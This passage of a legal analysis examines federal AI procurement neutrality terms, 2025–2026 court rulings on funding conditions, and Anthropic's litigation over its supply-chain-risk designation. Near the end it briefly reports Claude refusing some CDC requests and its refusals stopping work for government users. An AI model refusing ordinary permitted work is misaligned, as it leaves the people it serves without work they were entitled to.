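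GSA's removal of the DEI example in June and most of the neutrality language in September makes its clause look less one-sided, but critics still see room for abuse. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that testing models for bias is sensible but that she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content ideological to avoid working with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" could serve an administration with a political agenda, though he considers the final clause better balanced than the first draft.

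Vague terms give vendors a reason to be cautious, much as the burden of proof did for the veterans in *Speiser*. A developer that cannot tell which answers will count as ideological may make its model avoid a subject altogether. Agencies, and possibly other users, would then get a less useful product.

An agency usually buys the same model that the developer sells to the public. The order limits what "developers" may build into a model, and GSA's clause covers how a vendor designs and trains it. If a vendor can comply only by changing the shared model, a federal purchase will affect the answers given to millions of private users, and the condition starts to look like the use of leverage that the Court rejected in *Alliance for Open Society*.

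The government can reasonably answer that a vendor may not need to change the shared model. Vought told agencies to look at what a vendor does "at the model, system, and/or application level". He listed customizable instructions, added to a model's usual system prompt, among the controls an agency may ask about. A vendor could give government customers a version with different instructions and leave its public product unchanged. That would work like the affiliate in *Regan*, and it costs far less than training a second model. GSA's "reasonable efforts" standard also makes it easier to read "train" as requiring less than retraining.

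How well the buyer's-choice argument supports the neutrality terms depends on how the agency applies them. If officials accept a government version of the model with its own instructions, the terms are mostly a product specification and probably lawful. If officials reject a vendor because its public chatbot gives answers they dislike, they are judging speech outside the contract, and the argument no longer applies.

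Even for the government's own copy, the government-speech argument does little to justify the buyer's terms. An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarize immigration research is using it to learn, and nobody would mistake the answer for an official statement. A closer comparison is a public library's choice of its collection, which Rehnquist relied on in the filtering case. Agencies routinely choose what to read, and no publisher has a right to their subscriptions. A developer that objects only to what an agency will read on its own screens therefore has a poor case, unless the agency is really punishing the company for its opinions.

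### How a challenge might come to court

Anthropic's suits against the Department of War arose from limits on how the military could use its model, so they resemble GSA's abandoned license more than the neutrality principles. A company that challenged the principles themselves before any agency had enforced them would be bringing a facial challenge, as the clinics did in *Rust*. The government could respond by pointing to a valid application of the terms, such as to a chatbot on an agency's website or to the cybersecurity tool in the memo.

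A vendor would do better to wait until an agency had acted against it. It could then compare the answers that led to its suspension with answers the agency had accepted from other vendors. GSA's right to suspend "at any time" complicates this, because officials may not have to give a reason. The vendor would then need other evidence of motive. If an agency instead cited public statements by the company's executives, the case would be a retaliation claim under *Umbehr*, regardless of the contract's neutrality terms.

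The vendor would also need to show that the government had burdened the vendor's own speech. A developer makes editorial choices when it writes a system prompt or decides how a model should handle disputed subjects, and it could compare itself to a newspaper. The government would reply that an answer generated for one user, which no one at the company has seen, expresses no one's opinion. The developer's best evidence is its instructions to the model, because people wrote them and they apply to every conversation.

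Some vendors may prefer to challenge GSA's terms on procedural rather than constitutional grounds. Pullin and colleagues report that contractors criticized GSA for relying on informal rulemaking in its first draft, and the October clause is still a deviation awaiting a formal rule. A company could argue that GSA needed to finish the formal rule before imposing such significant terms on an entire market. Winning might only delay the clause, but the company would not have to prove that officials disliked its views or persuade a judge that a chatbot's answers are protected speech.

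## Court rulings on federal funding conditions, 2025 and 2026

The neutrality terms for AI were a small part of the conditions that the second Trump administration attached to federal money. From January 2025 it also set new conditions, many of them about diversity programs, for universities, charities, cities and ordinary contractors, and many recipients sued. Huberfeld and Lawrence, in *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions*, found 46 published decisions from 2025 that cite the 2013 ruling in *Alliance for Open Society*, compared with about a dozen in a normal year. Most of these disputes did not involve AI, but judges were interpreting the same kinds of terms that AI vendors sign.

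### Harvard's research grants

In April 2025 the administration sent Harvard University a list of demands about its governance and academic practices. Harvard refused them, and the administration froze more than $2.2 billion in research grants, according to the American Council on Education (ACE), which supports Harvard in the resulting lawsuit. Officials said they acted because Harvard had been slow to deal with antisemitism.

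Federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in September 2025 without a trial. She found that the government had retaliated against the university for protected speech, coerced it and imposed unconstitutional conditions on it. Harvard had relied on *Alliance for Open Society* to challenge the conditions, arguing that the government was using research money to change how the university expressed itself outside the research. Casey and Thanawala (2026) report in *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* that Burroughs saw little connection between the research and discrimination against Jews.

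The Justice Department had argued that the doctrine did not apply because the demands were a proposed settlement of possible civil rights violations. If courts accepted that argument, an agency could avoid the limits on funding conditions by accusing a recipient of a violation and then offering to settle.

In its appeal brief in *Harvard v. HHS* (2026), Harvard University argues that retaliation and viewpoint-based conditions are separate violations. To prove retaliation, a funding recipient must show the officials' motive, and under *Umbehr* the government can still win if it would have cut the money anyway. But a court can judge a condition largely from the document that contains it. An AI vendor that receives written demands is therefore in a better position than one that loses a contract without explanation.

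Burroughs's order restored about $2.7 billion. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Appeals Order Restoring $2.7 Billion in Funding to Harvard* reports that the government appealed in December 2025, after Harvard had received most of what it was owed for work already done. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on October 5, 2026 and had not ruled by early December.

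### How a certification creates liability

Most recipients get a standard form rather than a letter like Harvard's. The form includes a certification, a signed statement that the recipient is complying with some duty. In an executive order of January 21, 2025, Trump told agencies to put two new terms in every contract and grant. Under the first, the recipient agrees that its compliance with federal antidiscrimination law is "material to the government's payment decisions". Under the second, it certifies that it does not run any programs promoting DEI that violate that law.

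The first term helps the government use the False Claims Act. A company violates the Act if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

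Suppose a developer never tests a chatbot for dangerous capabilities but certifies that it did, and bills the agency $10 million. If a court treats the whole price as the government's loss, the developer owes $30 million plus penalties. If the developer had only promised to run the tests and then failed to, the agency would normally have only a breach of contract claim, worth far less.

A company that accepts the materiality term can still argue that the requirement is not material. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a requirement material just by calling it material. Courts also look at what the agency does when it learns of a violation, and continuing to pay weakens the agency's case that the requirement is material.

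It is much easier to identify a false statement about testing, which a developer either did or did not do, than to determine whether a diversity program violates antidiscrimination law. Two federal courts disagreed about whether the government could require funding recipients to certify that their diversity programs do not violate that law.

### Two courts on the diversity certification

Chicago Women in Trades is a nonprofit that prepares women for jobs such as plumbing and carpentry. Federal funding provides about 40 percent of its annual budget, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace. It sued in February 2025. In April, federal judge Matthew Kennelly barred the Labor Department from requiring the certification from the nonprofit or from any of the department's other contractors and grant recipients.

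Kennelly held that the certification probably violated the First Amendment because it regulated what a group did outside its federal grants, as Fenwick's *Trump’s DEI executive orders hit another judicial roadblock* explains. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Alliance for Open Society*. Kennelly was also troubled by the word "promoting", which he read as referring to speech. Nonprofit Issues' *IL Court requires funding for women in trades* quotes him as saying that government may not forbid people to advocate breaking the law unless they are inciting others to do it. A group could therefore promote an unlawful diversity program in a speech without losing constitutional protection.

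The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three other states, ruled the other way on February 6, 2026, vacating a nationwide injunction issued by Judge Adam Abelson. The plaintiffs were the city of Baltimore, a national association of university diversity officers and the American Association of University Professors. The case concerned their own grants and, because the order applied to every award, the terms on which anyone receives federal money.

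Chief Judge Albert Diaz acknowledged that the certification covered all of a recipient's programs, including those with no federal funding. That gave the court "some pause, but not enough". Recipients had to certify only that they were obeying antidiscrimination law, and the First Amendment doesn't give anyone a right to violate that law. The reasoning matches the rule from *FAIR*. Congress already imposes this duty directly, so the government may also make it a condition of funding, even for activities it doesn't pay for.

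The plaintiffs replied that the administration regarded all diversity programs as illegal. "Perhaps, but the Certification Provision doesn't say that," Diaz wrote. Because the plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, the court considered the words of the order and set aside evidence of how agencies were using it. Diaz reasoned that if officials misread antidiscrimination law, a recipient can challenge their reading when they enforce it.

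Diaz's answer is sound as a rule about facial challenges, since the order plainly has lawful applications. An employer that openly reserves jobs for one race, for example, has no valid objection to certifying that it doesn't. But the answer is less reassuring for a recipient with an ordinary mentoring program, which must sign first and may learn the government's interpretation only when it faces a claim for triple damages. Kennelly took more account of such a recipient's situation, though he gave less weight to the limit in the order's wording.

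Three days after the ruling, government lawyers cited it in a notice to the Ninth Circuit, which was considering similar orders (U.S. Department of Justice, *San Francisco AIDS Foundation v. Trump*, 2026). The Seventh Circuit had heard the government's appeal in the Chicago case on January 30. According to National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026), the judges criticized both sides but were harder on the government, which had never defined illegal DEI. Judge Ilana Rovner asked, "What type of DEI activities are still lawful, if any?" The Seventh Circuit had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

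In March 2026 Trump tried narrower wording, ordering contractors to certify that they do not engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities". University faculty and minority business owners sued, and the case went to Abelson, who had blocked the earlier certification. Wiessner (2026) reports in *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* that he declined to block the new one on October 14. Abelson read the order as covering only intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity, which federal law already forbids.

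Lawyers for the losing side welcomed that reading and said Abelson had also limited the order to work done under the specific contract containing the term. A contractor that relies on his interpretation in good faith has a better defense against a charge of knowingly lying, but another court could interpret the order differently. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., are challenging the same order in the same court.

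### How vague conditions chill speech

A condition has a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech to avoid the risk of violating it. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the 2025 certification had this effect and that the plaintiffs had been harmed enough to sue. Diaz adopted another court's description of a recipient's options as a "lose-lose-lose choice": change its programs so that it could sign safely, sign without changing them and risk a false certification, or give up the money.

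The plaintiffs' evidence included effects on people who had not signed anything. The National Science Foundation would not approve a professor's travel because it was unsure whether a project on gender disparities in science fit the president's orders. The diversity officers' association refunded conference registration fees after attendees canceled because of the orders. In the Chicago case, Kennelly wrote, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, that other organizations might avoid even starting a conversation with Chicago Women in Trades. A company with a federal contract has reason to be cautious about its partners' programs as well as its own.

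A chilling effect does not by itself make a condition invalid. A second executive order from January 2025 directed agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts without defining the term. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument that this was unconstitutionally vague. It relied on *Finley*, a case about decency in arts funding, in which the Supreme Court said that imprecise terms matter less when the government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign". Judge Diaz added that the order instructed only the president's subordinates, not the recipients of funding.

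However, Diaz wrote that canceling a grant because an employee put pronouns in an email signature would raise a First Amendment problem under *Alliance for Open Society*. The government had confirmed at oral argument that agencies would not do this and would look only at what a grant paid for.

An AI vendor that objects to a phrase such as "unsolicited ideological content" in GSA's clause will have to answer this part of the ruling. Its best reply is that the artists in *Finley* risked only a rejected application, while a vendor that certifies compliance with a vague term could owe triple damages. That liability is closer to the criminal and regulatory penalties for which the Supreme Court requires clearer language. The Fourth Circuit did not address this argument because the plaintiffs had challenged the certification on free speech grounds rather than for vagueness.

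### Law firms and their clients

In the spring of 2025 Trump issued orders against several large law firms. The orders revoked security clearances and directed agencies to examine the government contracts of the firms' clients, which gave clients with federal business a reason to hire someone else. Some firms settled, including Skadden, which promised $100 million of free legal work. Perkins Coie, WilmerHale and Jenner & Block sued, and each won before a different district judge in Washington.

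In Jenner's case the judge drew on *Alliance for Open Society* in finding that the government was using its control over security clearances as leverage to change the firm's speech. He also compared the order to the informal censorship the Supreme Court condemned in *Vullo*, where a regulator was accused of pressuring a group through its insurers. The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeals on May 14, 2026.

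Courts disagree about how far *Vullo* applies to federal funding. Kennelly doubted that ending a grant counts as coercion under *Vullo*, and a judge in Washington followed him in a case about the same diversity orders. These decisions can be reconciled with Jenner's victory. Chicago Women in Trades stood to lose its own grant, while the order against Jenner also threatened its clients' contracts. The law firm rulings will help an AI developer most if officials threaten its customers.

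### Contract claims and the Tucker Act

In its appeal brief in the Harvard case, the government put less weight on antisemitism and shifted its main argument from civil rights to contracts, according to Harvard Magazine's *Government Seeks to Move Funding Case to Contracts Court*. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyer Michael Velchik told the judges "there's no First Amendment right to money". He argued that any right to payment came from the grant agreements, so Harvard should have sued in the Court of Federal Claims.

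The Court of Federal Claims, in Washington, hears claims for money against the federal government. The Tucker Act of 1887 generally requires larger contract claims to go there. In an emergency ruling, *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court indicated that the Act can also cover disputes over canceled grants.

What a successful plaintiff gets can depend on which court hears the case. A district court can order an agency to stop enforcing a condition while the case continues. The Court of Federal Claims cannot issue such an order in an ordinary contract dispute, and it can rarely consider constitutional claims, because the First Amendment does not itself entitle anyone to payment. A vendor that wins there usually gets money, perhaps years later.

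The developer may not get much money either. Federal contracts commonly let an agency end them for its own convenience. Suppose an agency cancels a $10 million chatbot contract after the developer has done $2 million of work. Under the usual terms, the developer can recover the cost of that work, a reasonable profit on it, and some costs of closing down the contract, but not the profit it expected on the other $8 million. A start-up could run out of cash while waiting to be paid.

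The government's argument has some basis, since Harvard sought money promised in its grant agreements. But Harvard complained that officials had punished it for speech, and it could have made the same complaint if they had taken away something other than a grant. The First Circuit judges appeared to doubt that the case belonged in the claims court, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

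Other judges have split cases between two courts. Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight* reports that in June 2026 an Illinois federal court sent a dispute over two discontinued education grants to the claims court but found that it probably kept jurisdiction over the plaintiffs' First Amendment claims. Plaintiffs in that position may have to pay for two lawsuits over the same cancellation.

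Huberfeld and Lawrence point out that plaintiffs now lead with the First Amendment because the Tucker Act makes statutory and procedural arguments risky in district court. A recipient would normally argue first that the agency had broken a statute or skipped a required procedure, and a judge who agreed would not need to rule on the constitutional question. Plaintiffs may now overuse the First Amendment. In November 2026 the Seventh Circuit heard an Illinois nonprofit's challenge to cuts in its education grants, and the judges seemed to doubt that the cuts were viewpoint discrimination, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*.

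An AI vendor's procedural objections to GSA's clause are most useful before the agency awards the contract. At that stage, the vendor may be able to bring a bid protest, in which the Court of Federal Claims can block the purchase. If the vendor signs and the agency later cancels, the government will argue that the dispute is about the contract.

### Conditions from Congress and from officials

The Supreme Court developed its main rules on funding conditions in cases about statutes, such as the one that required AIDS groups to oppose prostitution. Presidents and their appointees wrote nearly all the conditions in dispute since 2025. Huberfeld and Lawrence argue that courts should treat conditions written by the executive branch differently from those set by statute.

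Under one definition, a condition is statutory if Congress wrote it or an agency adopted it through a formal process that Congress authorized, such as rulemaking. A condition is executive if officials impose it in some other way, such as through a letter, a settlement offer or a threat to withhold a discretionary benefit. By this definition, the demands on Harvard and the 2025 diversity certification were executive. A rule that made Medicare providers test unvaccinated staff for COVID-19 was statutory, even though an agency wrote it.

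Executive officials can impose conditions quickly, aim them at one target and keep them secret, while Congress has to debate in public and win majorities in both houses. But agencies need some informal discretion to run programs, which would be much harder if courts reviewed every email from a grants officer. Huberfeld and Lawrence therefore want judges to look for two signs that officials are using a program to control speech outside it. One is that the condition comes from someone who does not normally run the program, such as the president. The other is that it combines money from programs that Congress created separately.

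A Rhode Island case fits their theory closely. In 2025 the health and housing departments barred grants to programs that advanced "gender ideology", diversity programs or elective abortion. Groups led by the Rhode Island Coalition Against Domestic Violence challenged the conditions, and Judge Melissa DuBose held that they probably violated the First Amendment. She distinguished *Alliance for Open Society* and related cases, in which Congress had built the condition into a program. In this case, officials had added "extrinsic, extra-statutory conditions" to existing programs. The breadth of the conditions suggested to her that the departments were excluding a whole class of programs because of its viewpoint.

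Harvard's case also has both signs, since more than a dozen agencies had awarded the grants and the demands did not come from the officials who normally managed them. But Burroughs could rule for Harvard on retaliation regardless of who had made the demands.

The Fourth Circuit's ruling does not fit this pattern well. The president wrote the diversity certification, and it applied to every agency and program, so it should have drawn close scrutiny. But the government won because the certification only repeated an existing legal duty. On vagueness, the president's role helped the government, because Diaz saw less reason to worry about a president instructing his own staff than about Congress instructing an independent agency in *Finley*. In the WilmerHale case, the judge rejected one of the firm's arguments because it relied on limits on Congress's spending power and the order came from the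 president, though the firm won on other grounds.

In July 2026 a federal judge ruled for Illinois and a coalition of other states over a budget office regulation that lets agencies end a grant that no longer serves their "priorities". According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Wins Ruling to Protect Billions in Critical Federal Funding* (2026), the judge held that the administration had unlawfully relied on that provision to withdraw billions of dollars that Congress had set aside. Because the states objected that officials lacked authority, they did not have to show that anyone had interfered with speech.

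Together these rulings suggest that a court will first ask whether the condition only repeats a lawful duty. If so, who wrote the condition hardly matters to the free speech claim. Otherwise, the two signs can help the court decide whether officials are defining a program or using it as leverage.

The first sign is more useful than the second for AI purchasing. Trump ordered the ideological neutrality principle himself, which would count against it. He also applied it to every agency that buys an LLM, but government purchasing rules, such as ordinary cybersecurity clauses, routinely apply across agencies. If Congress wrote the principle into a statute, a developer could no longer object that the president had imposed it on his own, and would have to argue that it reaches the model the developer sells to the public.

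## Anthropic's suits against the Department of War, 2026

Like most recipients in the diversity cases, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, objected to a term that officials wanted it to sign, and it refused to sign. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two limits. The department went much further than buying from another company and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether officials were punishing the company's speech.

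### From the January memo to the designation

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and strikes a target on its own. The policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits technically.

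In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic that it would put Claude on a new internal platform only if the company dropped all its usage limits. Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to all the department's AI services contracts in a memo of January 9, 2026, which required each to include an "any lawful use" provision. He titled one part of the memo "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

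Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the department switch to another vendor. He also made his case publicly in a long January essay and a February *New York Times* interview, while the press reported on the negotiations.

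On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

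The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which he accused of "corporate virtue-signaling". He signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. On the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him "we are very close here".

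### Why two courts heard the dispute

Hegseth acted under two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of purchases for national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage an information technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. An agency head who finds such a risk can bar the supplier from the agency's contracts and their subcontracts. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

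Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review actions under section 4713, but not those under section 3252. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on March 9. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, and the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives in the federal district court in San Francisco.

In the first ruling, on March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

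### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on most of its claims. To win on its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to prove that it engaged in activity the First Amendment protects, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

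On the first point, the government argued that speech connected to contract negotiations receives no protection. Lin disagreed, citing two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus*, a 2018 case on public employees' union fees, the Court recognized that bargaining with the government can raise matters of great public concern. In *Vullo*, it rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. She held that Anthropic spoke on a public matter when it told the department and the public what its limits were and why it had them.

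The government did not contest the second point. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation and the directives, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if those measures remained in effect.

For the third, Lin relied on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also thought officials had little reason to announce the penalty on social media before the department had made any formal findings, unless they wanted to make an example of a critic.

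The burden then shifted to the government to prove that it would have, not just could have, taken the same actions if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Its lawyers argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin answered that the department had accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a danger, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government had also said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have saved Anthropic from punishment.

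That last inference is open to doubt. On February 24 Hegseth threatened the designation only if Anthropic kept refusing, which offered the company a way to avoid it. A lawyer's later argument about hidden changes does not show that he would have gone ahead if the company had agreed. Lin's better evidence is that the department's private emails stayed cordial while the public punishment grew. She described a negotiation that both sides thought might succeed, alongside a campaign against the company's public stance.

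### Sovereign power and the buyer's power

The government wanted Lin to use Pickering balancing, a test that gives officials more leeway when they act as buyers and that *Umbehr* extended to contractors. She held that the test did not apply because the government had used its sovereign power, its authority to regulate people who do not work for it.

The government went beyond ending a contract or declining to award one, as a buyer would. Trump permanently barred Anthropic from every agency, including those with no role in national security, and Hegseth told private companies to stop dealing with it even on work unrelated to the military. Officials also tried to deter other AI companies by making a public example of Anthropic. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the balancing test does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts.

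The department is acting as a buyer when it chooses not to use Claude in its own systems. It would be regulating a deal between two private companies if it ordered a bootmaker that supplies the Army to stop using Claude to answer questions on its shopping website. The government admitted that no statute authorized an order of that kind, and it did not defend it.

Lin then applied the balancing test anyway and reached the same result. She thought the dispute concerned the proper limits on government use of advanced AI, which is plainly a public matter, although the government described it as an argument over one contract's terms. The government cited national security and its loss of trust in Anthropic as competing interests, but she found that its measures went far beyond what was needed to address a hypothetical risk of sabotage.

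The government's behavior also undercut its explanation. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national defense three days before he called Anthropic a threat. After the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin saw no sign that the government sincerely feared Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

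At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment by ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on other grounds. Officials gave the company no chance to respond before labeling it an adversary, and a response would have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. Lin also read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms.

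### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department

A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas used nearly the same retaliation test as Lin and agreed on its first two parts, that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that exclusion from the department's supply chain is plainly a serious penalty. But he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. The long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that he relied mainly on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had responded with a large contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei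 published his January essay and acted against Anthropic only after he rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an executive action is lawful. He also read the post as mostly about business, because Hegseth had repeated the demand for access to Claude and complained of a "veto power" over military operations. Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

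Most of Anthropic's other arguments concerned the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 statute. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas noted that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing work for government users. He held that this could count as manipulating the product even if Anthropic meant well, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

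Anthropic replied that it cannot turn Claude off remotely. Katsas accepted that the company cannot alter an installed model, but pointed out that it shapes every new version through training and that the department cannot keep using old models forever. This argument is better than Michael's claim about sabotage during an operation, but it is incomplete because Lin had found that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

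The two judges also interpreted the same incidents differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. Separately, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Lin considered that matter largely settled because Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection, but Katsas thought the episode had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

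Katsas also excused the department's failure to give advance notice. The department had sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic had answered them, and Hegseth had declined in June to change his mind. Katsas reasoned that an earlier chance to respond would not have helped and that the department's need to act quickly satisfied due process.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled that the 2018 statute did not authorize the exclusion. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers may use its product does not commit such acts. At oral argument in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government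 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

Henderson also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will know it may be labeled a national security threat if it rejects the secretary's terms.

Her reading of the statute is more convincing. Sellers of commercial software often limit its use, for example when a customer's license expires or too many people log in. If a seller "manipulates" a product whenever it deliberately limits what the product will do, most software companies are potential supply chain risks, and only the secretary's judgment about necessity protects them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic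 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk.

Because Henderson found no statutory authority, she did not decide the First Amendment claim. Lin is therefore the only judge in the two cases to have ruled that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

### Cause and reach

Both courts agree that the department may choose its vendors. Lin's March order let it stop using Claude and switch to competitors by any lawful means, and in August she repeated that nobody disputed its freedom to choose.

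The courts disagree about why the department excluded Anthropic. Katsas stressed that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years, so the advocacy could not explain the exclusion. Lin applied the same reasoning to the usage limits, which the department had tolerated for just as long. Then, in early 2026, Hegseth's January memo made the limits unacceptable as a matter of policy, and the argument over them became public. The memo supports Katsas's explanation, because it applied to every AI vendor and Hegseth issued it before most of the publicity.

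Much of the remaining disagreement between the courts comes from the scope of the penalties they reviewed. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under section 4713, which covers the department's own purchases and the work its contractors do for it. A buyer that insists on unrestricted use has an obvious reason to keep a restricted product out of that work. Lin also reviewed the ban on use by every agency and the order to private companies. Under those measures, the Securities and Exchange Commission had to remove Claude from its website and the bootmaker had to find another chatbot. A disagreement over autonomous weapons cannot explain those steps, and retaliation explains them much better.

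That does not fully reconcile the rulings. Lin also found the section 3252 designation retaliatory, although it covered much the same military purchases as the designation that Katsas upheld, and both designations rested largely on Michael's memo. She thought the retaliation so clear that no reasonable person could find otherwise, while two appeals judges saw no causal connection in the events of the same weeks. If the government challenges her judgment on this point, it can argue that she should at least have held a trial on motive.

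Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which defines risk more narrowly. That left Anthropic subject to only one of the two designations.

### Refusing a term and speaking about it

The law professor Michael Dorf has argued that refusing a contract term is not speech, and *FAIR* supports his view. The law schools in that case could not turn unequal treatment of recruiters into protected expression by explaining that they meant it as a protest. Likewise, a seller that limits what customers may do with its product has taken a business position, and issuing a press release about its reasons does not make that position speech. Otherwise any company could turn a failed negotiation into a First Amendment case by publicizing it.

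Lin's ruling contains a reply to Dorf's argument that is compatible with most of it. She found the protected speech in Anthropic's statements about its limits, including those Amodei made directly to Hegseth. The department could refuse to do business with Anthropic because of the limits, but it could not punish the company for defending them. On this view, Anthropic can still win even if Dorf is right about refusals, as long as it proves that officials were reacting to its statements. The government argued in Lin's court that no speech was at issue at all, which is a broader claim than Dorf's argument requires.

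In practice, a vendor's refusal of a contract term is hard to separate from its speech about that refusal. The vendor has to tell the buyer that it is refusing, and will usually say why. When the refusal concerns surveillance or weapons, reporters will ask about it. If judges accept the refusal as a complete explanation whenever a public dispute ends in a failed deal, officials can punish a company for the publicity and cite the refusal as their reason. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about publicizing disagreements with the department. But if judges treat every insult from an official as proof of retaliation, a company could protect its contract by provoking a public dispute.

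An agency that has merely failed to agree on terms with a company buys elsewhere. The company's refusal becomes a weaker explanation for the agency's actions as the agency does more to hurt the company outside the deal.

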